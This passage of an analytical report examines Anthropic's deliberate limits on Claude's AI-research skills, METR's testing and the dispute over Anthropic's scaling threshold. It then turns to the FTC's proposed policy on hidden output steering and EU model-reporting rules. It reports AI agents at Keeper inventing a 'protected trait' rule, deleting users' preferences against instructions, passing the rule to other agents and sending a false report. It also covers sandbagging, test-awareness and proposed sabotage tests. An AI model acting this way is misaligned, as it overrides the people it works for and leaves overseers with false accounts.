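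### Whether the skill is missing or hidden

The statement that Anthropic "limited gains" during training could describe two different procedures. Anthropic could have left out practice in optimising kernels, so that the model never fully developed the skill. This would resemble filtering the training data, and the model's failures would reflect the limits of its ability. Or Anthropic could have let the model learn the skill and then trained it to perform worse, in which case the skill might still be in the weights, as it is in password-locked models.

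The outside testing described below shows that an early version of the model was better at AI research than the released one. This suggests that Anthropic may have trained some of the skill away, but it isn't proof. Developers can make several versions from one partly trained model, and the released version may have branched off before the stronger one learned the skill.

Further training could help show whether a skill is hidden or missing, because a hidden skill returns after a few correct examples, while a missing one takes far more. The result would matter to anyone assessing the danger of stolen weights, because a thief could do the same training.

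Punto Informatico's *Claude sabota il lavoro degli utenti?* reports that Edwin Arbus, of Anthropic's communications team, argued that the limit affects what the model can do and doesn't silently sabotage anyone's work. That distinction is fair if the model lacks the skill, because it is then giving its best answer. But if the model has learned to hold the skill back, its kernel code is deliberately weaker than it could be, even though Anthropic has disclosed the limit in general terms.

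In both cases, a customer who hasn't read about the limit may not realise it exists, because the model can still write a kernel and explain it fluently. The customer might conclude that the kernel can't run much faster, when Anthropic has chosen not to sell a model that is better at this work.

### The version that METR tested

Before the model's release, METR tested an early version codenamed Model 3 Early. According to thezvi, who quotes the system card at length, this version "was stronger on AI R&D [research and development] capabilities than the released model".

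METR judged Model 3 Early to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks (those whose results are easy to check). It thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research and development at Anthropic, but said it was uncertain. Its summary also includes Anthropic's internal tests, in which the model solved a clear majority of a set of research tasks that each represented about a month of unpublished academic work. The model also nearly reached the top score on a long task; earlier models had solved between half and three-quarters of it.

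In the passages that thezvi quotes, the name "Claude Mythos 5.2" appears in square brackets, apparently in place of METR's codename. This makes it easy to mistake the results for those of the model Anthropic released.

A test of a stronger version can put an upper limit on what a weaker one can do. If Model 3 Early can't fully automate Anthropic's research, the released version, which is weaker at that work, almost certainly can't either. But Model 3 Early's high scores don't apply to the released version, which may solve many fewer of the month-long research tasks. METR's result doesn't show how many fewer. The two versions probably perform more similarly on tasks unrelated to AI research.

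The test is also a poor measure of how the released model tends to behave, because later training can make a model more cautious or more likely to stop early without making it less skilful. Testers need to use Mythos 5.2 itself to find out whether it leaves work unfinished.

However, the stronger version may be the better one to test when judging what happens inside Anthropic, because holding back a skill in the version sold to customers doesn't slow employees who use a different one. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes a separate METR investigation of the company, published on 5 November. It covered three unreleased models, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. The newspaper reports that unreleased models such as these caused the speed-up METR found in Anthropic's research.

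### The dispute over Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its published set of rules for deciding when a model needs stronger precautions. One threshold concerns AI that greatly speeds up AI research. In the system card, Anthropic sets this threshold at a doubling of its own rate of progress and concludes that internal use of Mythos 5.2 does not double the pace of its overall research and development.

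The evidence was close to the threshold. Anthropic estimated from its models' benchmark scores that its rate of progress had risen to 1.88 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.62 to 2.28). When it refitted the trend 100 times, 32 results were 2 or higher. Thezvi objects that Anthropic can't rule out a factor of two on these figures and so should have treated the threshold as reached. He calls the limitations listed in the card "motivated grasping at straws".

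METR published a similar estimate a few days before the release, putting the rate of progress since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought, based on the report and Anthropic's policy, that the company had already crossed the threshold.

The best argument for Anthropic's conclusion is that AI may not have caused the whole speed-up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If $g$ is the new rate of progress divided by the old one and $s$ is the share of the increase due to AI, the speed-up from AI alone is

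$$1 + s(g - 1)$$

With Anthropic's $g = 1.88$ and METR's $s = 0.8$, this gives about 1.70, or about 2.02 at the top of Anthropic's interval ($g = 2.28$). By this measure, a speed-up below two looks considerably more likely. But METR called the 80% figure very uncertain, and the argument works only if the threshold counts the part of the speed-up that AI caused, rather than faster progress from any source.

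METR also warned that the benchmarks could exaggerate the acceleration, because they measure tasks that are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period used for comparison. The estimate could also be too low if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further. These reservations are good reasons to be unsure which side of the line Anthropic was on, but they don't justify much confidence that it was below.

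The day after the release, Anthropic accepted that it had met the threshold, although on different grounds. It did so in an update to its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public in the United States. The policy applies when Anthropic either observes or expects a certain acceleration. Anthropic wrote that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not because of what it had observed from current models. This is consistent with the system card, which assessed one model, but someone who read only the card would have had a more reassuring picture of the company than someone who read the S-1.

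Thezvi thinks Anthropic may have made Mythos 5.2 worse at AI research partly to keep it under the threshold. The timing makes this plausible, but he offers no direct evidence, and the limit could be explained equally well if Anthropic didn't want to help other developers.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's report, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence it considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster, though he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He promised that Anthropic would report on its pace of progress and where it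 stands relative to the policy.

### What happened at Keeper

In late November, software developers began to claim that Claude was sabotaging their work, especially in machine learning. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) describes the most detailed case, at the matchmaking company Keeper. Keeper's chief executive, Jake Kozloski, asked Google's Gemini 4 Neon model to look for sabotage in the company's code, then announced that Claude had "silently" added rules to ignore members' stated preferences about skin tone. He also accused Claude of deliberately damaging a model that estimates IQ, but was still collecting the logs for that claim.

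A Keeper engineer assembled a timeline from Claude's work logs and the company's messages and code history. Neon summarised the timeline, and Kozloski published it with four redacted exhibits. The work involved several AI agents, which are copies of a model that each handle part of a job and pass on their results.

| Date in 2026 | Keeper's account |
|---|---|
| 15 October | An engineer told Claude to test every preference about looks, including skin tone. |
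| 20 October | The head of machine learning said to keep every preference unless it reduced accuracy, and Claude agreed. Within about 90 minutes, one helper agent had labelled ethnicity a "protected trait" and shelved it, and another had added skin tone. |
| 22 October | Claude told the engineer that skin-tone preferences would stay. A reviewing agent later said a human should decide, but the agent fixing the code deleted them. Claude reported that it had fixed "two real problems". |
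| 19 November | Claude drafted a message assuring the head of machine learning that the system used all the preferences. It recorded 11 minutes later that, in a sample of members, one in seven no longer had any preferences about looks that the system could use. |
| 20 November | Another agent applied the rule that skin tone is protected to a new task. |

Keeper says that about 6.5% of the members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences entirely. The code discarded a whole preference if any part of it mentioned skin tone, so a member who asked for light skin and blue eyes also lost the preference for blue eyes. Nearly a quarter of the losses included other traits, which would be about 1.6% of the members who had described looks. The same rule discarded preferences about features that Keeper's model doesn't track, such as freckles. So some deletions had an ordinary technical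 reason, but the published code lists skin tone as a protected field.

These logs are fairly good evidence that the agents broke an instruction, but much weaker evidence about the training limit in Fable 5.2. The code change lists Claude Opus 5.5 as a co-author, and most of the events happened weeks before Fable 5.2 came out. Choosing which preferences a matchmaking service should use is also very different from optimising kernels for AI chips.

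### Whether the change was silent

Crémieux, one of two people Kozloski invited to check the logs, thought the word "silently" was too strong. Claude had told the engineer on 22 October that "the fix drops those preferences", and the summary submitted with the code for review mentioned this in one line. Kozloski replied that no human had read all the code, at a company that ships about a million lines a week, and that nobody had asked for the rule.

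Other critics thought the engineers had ignored a request for permission, because the logs contain the words "unless you say yes". Kozloski says those words were about a different question, and that Claude had said it would keep members' written preferences by default.

Crémieux is right that Claude did not hide the change from everyone, but a line in a code summary is easy to miss. A shortened update for Keeper's leadership on 22 October mentioned ethnicity but left out skin tone, and the draft of 19 November was wrong. The head of machine learning could not have learned about the deletion from either message.

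Kozloski calls this lying, but it was a lie only if the agent that wrote the November draft had the correct information at the time. According to the timeline, the agent wrote its note about missing preferences eleven minutes after the draft, so it may have discovered the problem in between. The complete log of that session might show whether it did. Either way, the practical result for Keeper was that people made decisions based on a false report.

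### Anthropic's explanation

Arbus denied that Anthropic had trained Claude to sabotage work. He attributed the behaviour to "overcaution", in which Claude "gets overly attached to rules it makes for itself during long-running tasks". He also confirmed that Anthropic had used hidden limits on some AI research requests for two days in June.

Keeper's timeline shows how this could happen. The first helper agent chose a cautious label for ethnicity. The next one extended the label to skin tone, and the agent fixing the code treated it as a requirement. By November, an agent on another task had adopted it as an established rule. An agent that reads such a rule in a project's files may be unable to tell whether the customer or another agent wrote it.

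Soha's *Điều Anthropic thừa nhận về Claude* reports Arbus's claim that overcaution also occurs in work outside machine learning, in Anthropic's own projects, and in Opus 5.5, which did not have the training change. Keeper's case fits this claim, since Opus 5.5 worked on the code. Two other complaints also fit. Youssof Al Toukhi, who runs a mobile game studio, said Claude treated a non-binding draft consultation paper as law and broke advertising tracking for 60% of his test players. A programmer called Wappy said Claude had written arbitrary caps into his software and that later sessions treated them as fixed.

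However, overcaution explains the spread of the rule at Keeper better than it explains the incorrect message to the head of machine learning, and it doesn't explain why the first agent applied the label. Claude's general training on discrimination is a likely cause of the label, because many laws protect people from unequal treatment based on race. If so, one of Anthropic's policy goals did affect Keeper's product, though Anthropic never intended this.

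### Why confessions and audits are weak evidence

Some users questioned Claude about what it had done. When one pressed it about Keeper, Claude replied, "That was sabotage of that user, full stop", but added that it couldn't confirm or rule out a motive. Punto Informatico reports that Drew Breunig, founder of Cmpnd, argued that such questioning proves nothing, because a chatbot nearly always apologises after a long and disappointing session, even when it made the right choice.

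A confession also adds little information. A model asked about another user's project has only the questioner's account. Even in the original session, it may have only the text of its earlier work, with no reliable record of what caused each choice. Its explanation is then a guess, which the user's anger or the word "sabotage" can easily influence.

Asking another model to audit the code has a related problem, because the prompt can reveal what the user expects to find. Kozloski said he simply told Neon to check whether Claude had sabotaged the code. Wappy asked Neon to find places where Opus had added "unnecessary guardrails, arbitrary blocks, and nonsense", and Neon classified 142 of 413 changes (about 34%) as "security theater". Most large projects contain odd restrictions, dead code and mistakes, so the auditor will usually have something to report.

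How much a positive report should change anyone's mind depends on how often the auditor would give one when there is no sabotage:

$$\frac{P(\text{sabotage} \mid \text{report})}{P(\text{no sabotage} \mid \text{report})} = \frac{P(\text{sabotage})}{P(\text{no sabotage})} \times \frac{P(\text{report} \mid \text{sabotage})}{P(\text{report} \mid \text{no sabotage})}$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1% of projects contain deliberate sabotage, and that an auditor with a leading prompt reports sabotage in 90% of those projects and 60% of the others. A positive report then raises the probability of sabotage from 1% to only about 1.5%. If a neutral prompt cut the 60% to 5% and left the 90% unchanged, a positive report would raise the probability to about 15%. Whoever runs the auditor could estimate its rate of false reports by having it review code from human programmers and several models,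 with the authors' names removed.

An audit can still find things that people can check. At Keeper, Neon's search led to a real rule in the code, and anyone with access can confirm that the rule discarded preferences. The search can't establish whether Claude or Anthropic intended harm. Al Toukhi's own audit shows why it also helps to trace who wrote each change. It found 58 unwanted policies in his game and attributed only about 40 of them to AI agents and the rest to teammates or to default settings that nobody had finished.

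### A stronger comparison

The complaint closest to AI research came from Astropulse, a pixel artist who trains image models. A model that Claude had helped build still produced broken images after 24,000 training steps, while one built with Neon produced clean images after 4,000. He said Claude had ignored his instructions and built something different from what it described. Arbus replied that the Neon session had started from Claude's work. If so, Neon may have benefited from code and failed experiments that Claude didn't have. With only one run of each, we also can't tell how much of the difference was luck.

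Arbus asked Astropulse for his session IDs, which could help Anthropic find out what happened. But this would leave the evidence with Anthropic, the company under suspicion. Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of faster AI development, asked for outside tests showing that Claude doesn't sabotage machine-learning research.

Such a test could use kernels, since writing them is one of the skills Anthropic says it limited. Training a language model and simulating the weather can both involve multiplying large tables of numbers. Testers could give a model the same slow multiplication program in two separate sessions and change only the stated purpose, from training a language model to forecasting the weather. Both sessions would start with identical files and have the same time and computing budget. The testers would then measure the speed of each finished program with a test the model hadn't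 seen.

If the skill is missing, the stated purpose shouldn't matter, and Fable 5.2 should do about as well as Opus 5.5 with both descriptions. If the model holds back when it recognises AI research, its programs should be slower only when they are for a language model. If the cause is overcaution, both models would add unrequested rules in both kinds of session, probably more often in long ones. Reviewers could count these rules by comparing each result with the original instructions, without knowing which model produced it or what purpose the testers had given. They should also record whether the model's final report mentioned each departure, since the argument over "silently" was about this.

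The test would need many runs. If a model reaches a target speed about half the time, then with 400 runs per description, the difference between the two success rates would have a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so a true difference of ten points would usually be clearly distinguishable from chance. The runs should cover many different programs, because a result from one program might not apply to others.

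Testing is also difficult because Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict. Artificial kernel exercises might therefore miss problems that customers encounter. Testers could reduce this risk by rerunning real projects from users who agree to share them, starting from the files as they were before any AI model changed them.

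## The US Federal Trade Commission's proposed policy on altered outputs

Keeper's chief executive accused Claude of silently replacing his company's instructions with its own rule. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that acts against companies for misleading their customers, proposed to treat some hidden changes to a model's outputs as deception. The proposal covers a developer's deliberate design choices, so it would probably not cover the events at Keeper if Anthropic is right that overcaution caused them. The FTC was more concerned with politics, especially state laws against discrimination.

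### From an executive order to a draft

*FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), a guide by the law firm Arnold & Porter, traces the proposal to Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on 11 December 2025. In the order, Trump told the FTC to explain how Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", would override state laws that "require alterations of the truthful outputs of AI models". He singled out Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act as a law that could "force AI models to produce false results".

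In July 2025, Trump had already barred federal agencies from buying models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas". Governments have a lot of freedom over what they buy, but applying the same idea to products that private companies sell to the public goes much further. In a joint comment on the proposal, the digital rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) accept that the purchasing rule may well be lawful but oppose extending it to the private market.

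The FTC (2026) voted 2–0 to seek public comment on the draft, which it released on 1 July 2026. Comments closed on 31 July. The FTC had not adopted a final version by 31 August, when the Federal Register still listed the *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal with no effective date.

Even a final version of the policy statement would create no new legal duties. *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026), by the law firm BCLP, describes a policy statement as normally the least binding guidance an agency can give. The FTC uses such a statement to tell companies how it reads existing law and whom it might investigate. But an investigation is expensive, so a company may change its product to avoid one even if it expects to win in court.

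### The argument for treating steering as deception

The FTC applies a test it has used since 1983. According to Mondaq's *FTC Takes Aim At AI Accuracy*, the test has three parts: a claim, omission or practice must be likely to mislead consumers, the consumers must be acting reasonably, and the matter must be material, meaning likely to affect what they do or decide about the product.

The FTC reasons that AI companies have told the public, "explicitly and implicitly", that their systems aim to give the best output that technology and resources allow. It concludes that people reasonably expect accuracy unless the company tells them otherwise. If a developer steers the answers towards another aim without saying so, it misleads the people who believed the claim. This is material because they may pay for a service that doesn't work as advertised, or follow advice that is worse than it needed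 to be.

The FTC's example is a developer that secretly trains a model to "correct" what the developer sees as historical injustices when someone asks a factual question. In *Comments of Free Press*, Jindia, Benavidez and Wood (2026) reply on behalf of the media advocacy group that telling a customer about slavery would hardly steer an answer away from what the customer wanted. But adding context to a fact is different from replacing it, and the FTC's wording seems aimed at replacement, though a clearer example would have helped.

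The FTC's argument is weakest in its evidence for what consumers expect. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the FTC cites one AI developer's finding that people accept outputs without fact-checking them over 90% of the time. This shows that people rely on the answers, but not what they believe about the developer's aims. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF point out that the FTC cites no survey, study or complaint data on those beliefs, even though it requires companies to have evidence for their claims.

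They also note that the advertisements the FTC quotes make different promises. xAI sells its model Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion for unfiltered answers", while Anthropic describes Claude as trained to be "safe, accurate, and secure". Customers who have read Anthropic's description have some reason to expect that safety will occasionally limit an answer, unlike those who have read only xAI's.

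The FTC distinguishes steering from technical error. Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong date for a treaty. If the model made a mistake, the error alone doesn't violate Section 5, although the company could still be liable for understating how often such errors happen. If the developer had a political reason for training the model to give that date, the same answer could be evidence of deception. The answer doesn't show which happened, so investigators would need the training data, the instructions given to the model, or a comparison between versions like the ones researchers have used to study censorship in Chinese models.

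The FTC writes that a company's reasons for deceiving consumers "are irrelevant to the application of Section 5". This follows because the test depends on what a customer reasonably believes, and a customer is just as misled when the developer meant well. Under the FTC's theory, a developer therefore couldn't defend a hidden change by showing that it was trying to prevent harm or obey a state law. Sayyed (2026), in a comment on the website of the think tank TechFreedom, agrees that AI products have no exemption from Section 5 and describes several of the draft's principles as settled law.

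The FTC is less clear about which aims it means. Its press release refers to "undisclosed ideological objectives", but the central sentence of the draft covers steering towards any "unexpected objectives". Read literally, that would include a developer that weakens answers to protect its business.

### What a company would have to disclose

A company may still put another aim ahead of accuracy if it discloses this. According to an FTC summary reproduced in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the disclosure must make clear that the company is prioritising objectives other than those consumers asked for or would expect.

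Under the FTC's proposal, a sentence in the terms of service isn't enough, and a single notice probably isn't either if the company later buries it in fine print or distracts from it with advertising. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) adds that a small, late disclosure can't make up for a prominent false claim, and that the notice has to be more visible and persistent the further the product departs from what people expect. A chatbot that plays a pirate needs little explanation, but one that looks neutral while favouring one party's account of an election would need a warning that users keep seeing.

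Companies would still struggle to know when they had disclosed enough. Arnold & Porter asks whether a platform could just state that it designs its outputs to comply with the law, including laws against discrimination. That statement would be true and easy to understand, but customers would not learn from it which answers change or by how much.

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF object that the FTC wants companies to confess to an ideology. They would prefer that companies disclose plain facts, such as the sources of the training data, results on established tests, and the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts before the user's words. They cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some disclosure of system prompts. Disclosing facts is a better standard than a confession, because anyone can check a published prompt against the one in use.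 But a system prompt doesn't show what a developer has trained into the weights, which includes Anthropic's limit on AI research skills in Fable 5.2 and much of the political censorship in DeepSeek's R1. To disclose those changes, a developer would have to describe the training.

### The conflict with Colorado

Colorado's original AI Act gave companies a broad duty to avoid outputs that could lead to a disparate impact, which is a disadvantage to one group even if nobody intended it. Colorado replaced the Act with a revised version in May 2026. The FTC objects that the revised version can still make an AI company liable for discrimination that results from a customer's use of its product. To avoid that liability, the company might alter accurate outputs. If it did so without telling its customers, the FTC could accuse it of deception, and compliance with Colorado's law would be no defence.

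Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF describe a much narrower law. From 1 January 2027, it will cover automated tools that materially influence decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care, education and public benefits. Developers must document their tools, and the businesses that use them must notify the people affected. The liability clause divides fault in cases of discrimination that state law already prohibits, and a developer is liable only for uses it intended, advertised or otherwise provided for. On this description, the law does not require any company to falsify an output. The FTC's better argument is that fear of liability might lead a company to do so anyway.

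The FTC goes further and suggests that Section 5 may override, or "preempt", the state law. Congress can write preemption into a statute, but it did not do so in the FTC Act, so the FTC relies on implied preemption. Courts find implied preemption when a company can't obey both the federal and the state law, or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

The FTC's own disclosure standard makes impossibility preemption hard to prove. If a prominent notice prevents the deception, a company can obey both laws by adjusting its outputs to satisfy Colorado and telling its customers. Obeying both would be impossible only if Colorado prohibited the notice or required the company to lie. The FTC might do better with obstacle preemption, which applies when a state law interferes with the purpose of a federal one. Arnold & Porter suggests that the FTC could argue that laws like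 Colorado's make hidden distortion more likely, because they push developers into changes that are hard to disclose fully. The FTC would need evidence that developers are making such changes.

Critics also question whether the FTC has the authority to decide this. EPIC, a privacy research group, argues in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) that only Congress can displace the state laws, and that Congress has tried and failed to pass a ban on state AI regulation. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF note that the Federal Communications Commission once tried to enforce a policy statement about internet access against the cable company Comcast. A federal appeals court threw out the order in 2010 because such statements "are not delegations of regulatory authority". The three groups add that Executive Order 14365 calls for separate legislation to override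 state laws, which would hardly be necessary if a policy statement could do it. These are strong objections to the preemption claim, but they have less force against the claim that the FTC may sue a company that misleads its customers, since no state law can authorise such deception.

EPIC also argues that a reasonable consumer expects companies to obey the law, so obeying Colorado's law can't deceive anyone. This argument is only partly convincing, because customers may well assume that a company follows the law without knowing that the law has changed the score they are paying for. EPIC also overstates the FTC's position when it writes that the FTC treats compliance itself as deceptive. The FTC objects to compliance that alters outputs without adequate disclosure.

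### Which hiring score is accurate

In some areas that Colorado's law covers, such as hiring, it can be hard to identify the accurate output. Suppose a software company sells a tool that scores applicants for call-centre jobs. The company trained it on records of past employees to predict who would get a good rating from their manager after a year. In those records, people with gaps in their work history had slightly lower ratings. More women than men have such gaps, so the tool recommends fewer women. To reduce this disparate impact, the company makes a second version that ignores the gaps.

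The table uses invented numbers. One hundred men and one hundred women apply, and each version recommends 80 people. The last two columns give the number of those 80 who would do well by each measure.

| Version | Men recommended | Women recommended | Would get a good rating | Would resolve enough calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses work gaps | 50 | 30 | 55 | 57 |
| Ignores work gaps | 40 | 40 | 53 | 59 |

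The original version is more accurate when judged by managers' ratings, since 69% of its recommendations turned out well, compared with 66% for the adjusted version. An employer who wanted to predict those ratings would therefore get a slightly worse tool after the change. If the seller did not disclose the change and kept advertising the most predictive score it could build, the FTC would have a fairly strong case.

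The adjusted version is more accurate when judged by calls resolved, at 74% compared with 71% for the original. This could happen if managers had marked down people who took time off, for reasons unrelated to their work. The original score would then accurately predict an unfair rating. But ratings may also capture something that call counts miss, such as helping colleagues. Deciding which version is more accurate therefore requires first choosing what the score should predict.

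The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* objects that the FTC treats any attempt to address bias as a loss of accuracy. Jindia and colleagues similarly cite research showing that incomplete data, or data that reflect past inequality, can bias a system's results. The calls column is an example of this. But the ratings column shows that reducing a disparity can also have a real drawback, which an employer is entitled to know about.

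EPIC argues that job applicants also have a reasonable expectation that the process won't discriminate against them, and that algorithmic discrimination is probably an "unfair" practice under the same Section 5. It cites the FTC's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, in which the FTC found that the company's facial recognition system had harmed Black, Asian, Latino and women customers in particular. If both theories held, the seller could face a deception claim for adjusting the score without disclosing it and an unfairness claim for leaving it unadjusted.

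The seller can avoid much of this difficulty by describing the score precisely. It could tell employers that the tool ignores work gaps, and that this makes it about three percentage points less successful at predicting managers' ratings. Employers could check this statement without anyone having to settle whether the ratings were fair.

### Free speech and who decides what is true

Chatbot answers about history or politics are harder for the FTC to deal with than hiring scores, because the agency would be judging speech. TechFreedom (2026) argues that an AI system's answers are its developer's speech, and that they are only sometimes commercial speech, for instance when the user wants advice about products. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF compare post-training decisions to editing. They rely on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the US Supreme Court held that social media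 companies engage in protected expression when they choose what to display. They argue that no one would accept an agency that made a newspaper print a warning whenever the agency thought the paper had put ideology before accuracy.

Arnold & Porter expect the FTC to answer that it is policing misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment does not protect. Whether this argument succeeds depends on what the FTC penalises. It has taken action against DoNotPay for claiming that a chatbot could replace a lawyer, and against IntelliVision for claims about its facial recognition software. Both cases concerned what a company told customers about its product. A case against a developer that advertised "no political training" but did such training would be similar. But if a case relied only on a general promise of good answers, the FTC would have to decide what a good answer is, which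 would make the comparison with a newspaper much stronger.

The critics doubt that the FTC would decide this fairly. The draft names "so-called 'equity'" as an aim that might suppress accuracy, which puts the FTC on one side of a political argument. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF say the government has taken no action against xAI over Grok, even though after one update Grok kept raising "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. They call the proposal jawboning, which Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has defined as using official speech "to inappropriately compel private action". A company that feared an investigation might change its model to suit the government without the FTC having to defend its theory in court.

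Officials can also be wrong about the facts. The same three groups point out that the government's health agency now rejects the statement that vaccines do not cause autism, contrary to the World Health Organization's review of the evidence. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, object to the government becoming "the arbiter of truth". A later FTC, under either party, could use the same theory against models whose answers on climate or American history it disliked.

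A more technical objection is that no unaltered model exists for the FTC to protect. *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), by the law firm ZwillGen, explains that a model without post-training mirrors the patterns in its training text, and that any reliability it has comes from further design choices. This is a good argument against a general duty to be accurate, but a weaker one against investigating a particular change. Researchers can show what a single stage of training altered by comparing a model with and without it, as the Tulu 3 experiments on summaries did. The FTC could then compare the result with what the company told its customers, without needing a perfectly neutral model.

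Some commenters accept the FTC's starting point. FDD, a national security think tank, argues in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) that people now rely on AI for financial, legal and medical guidance, so the integrity of these systems is a consumer protection issue. Even the three digital rights groups agree that ordinary deception law may apply if a company says its product does one thing and secretly designs it to do another. Commenters mostly disagree about whether selling a chatbot as helpful and accurate amounts to a promise that no other aim has shaped its answers. The International Center for Law & Economics complains that, apart from a few straightforward examples, the draft doesn't identify which practices would break the law.

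### Refusals, fallbacks and silently weaker answers

Disputes over the draft have centred on politics and discrimination, so applying its test to the safeguards in Claude Fable 5 and similar models is an interpretation that the FTC or a court could reject.

A safety refusal is unlikely to mislead anyone about the answer, because the user can see that there isn't one. It could still be deceptive if the model gave a false reason, such as claiming not to know something its developer trained it to withhold. ZwillGen reports that the draft exempts cybersecurity measures and limits on speech that the First Amendment doesn't protect. Some refusals would fall outside that exemption, since much of the biology that models decline to discuss is ordinary published science. But an honest refusal probably doesn't need the exemption.

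The sales claims are more open to a charge of deception than the refusals themselves. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* notes that the deception test covers half-truths, and that misleading even a small share of consumers can be enough. A biologist who bought a subscription because Anthropic said fallback affected under 5% of Fable 5's sessions could argue that the average misled them. Anthropic could reply that it also announced which subjects the safeguards covered.

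A visible fallback comes close to what the FTC wants, because the user sees a notice at each switch. A company that builds on the API and doesn't pass the notice on to its customers would be a more natural enforcement target than Anthropic. Arnold & Porter warn that businesses which build on other companies' models could face enforcement too.

The theory best fits answers that a developer deliberately makes worse without any sign to the user, who is paying for their quality. The hidden limits that Anthropic applied to some AI development requests in June 2026 fit this description. Anthropic's safety reasons would not be a defence, because motive is irrelevant. Anthropic could point to its system card, which did describe the limits, but under the FTC's standard, a disclosure that few customers would have read looks a lot like fine print.

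The draft might nevertheless allow a developer to weaken individual answers without notice, provided that it disclosed the general practice prominently enough. For example, a permanent banner could state that the model deliberately gives worse help with some AI development requests and won't indicate when. Customers would then know about the practice, but not which of their answers it had affected.

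## Laws that make frontier developers report on their models

The FTC's theory of deception depends on what a company has led its customers to believe. A newer group of laws requires developers of the most advanced models to report on them whether or not they have misled anyone. Lawmakers wrote these rules mainly to prevent disasters such as a biological attack, so the rules deal much more with how a model could be misused than with the quality of the answers ordinary users get.

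The European Union has the most detailed reporting rules. Its AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to meet those duties.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, with enforcement starting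 a year later.

### What goes into a Model Report

Under the Code, a developer must write a Model Report before putting a model on the market. The report describes what the model can do, how the developer trained it, and how the versions on sale or in use differ in their risks and safeguards. It also includes the system prompt and a list of topics the model should refuse. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* suggests checking the reported prompts against any that outsiders have extracted from the product.

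The developer then has to justify its view that the risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would fail. The report must contain all the test results that bear on those risks and explain how the testers elicited and scored the model's answers. For each relevant test, it must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs. A reader might notice from these, for example, that a low score came from refusals.

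The developer must also compare the model's risks when safeguards are in place to the risks of the "fully elicited" model. This comparison is similar to the safety gap, but it is of risk instead of capability. The Code allows a developer to express risk in words such as "moderate" or "critical", so this part of the report does not have to include a number. The report must also compare the different versions' test scores, which would give a better idea of the size of the gap.

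### Elicitation, sandbagging and the versions to test

The Code requires "at least state-of-the-art" elicitation and gives fine-tuning, better prompts, tools and more computing time as examples. Testers must match the skill of the people who might plausibly misuse the model. If those people could retrain it, asking it questions through the ordinary app would not be enough. OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss is the kind of test this standard calls for.

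Testers must also minimise the risk that the model deceives them, which under the Code includes sandbagging, where a model detects a test and deliberately does worse. A model does not sandbag in this sense if its developer deliberately trained the skill away, although the score may look the same. Refusals can also lower a score, so the Code requires developers to give test teams the engineering support to find and fix them.

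To meet these duties, a developer must test more than the product it sells. The Code's definition of "model" generally covers every version that contributes to the systemic risk, including the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and any widely used versions. Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5 and a helpful-only version of them would therefore all count as versions of one model.

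Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than one that has already been through the process, or the developer searched early and found nobody suitable. They should get adequate access, which can include the model's internal signals, its written reasoning and a helpful-only version. Under the Code, 20 business days is enough for most tests. But the Code requires much of this access only "as appropriate", so developers and evaluators could disagree about what a particular evaluator needs.

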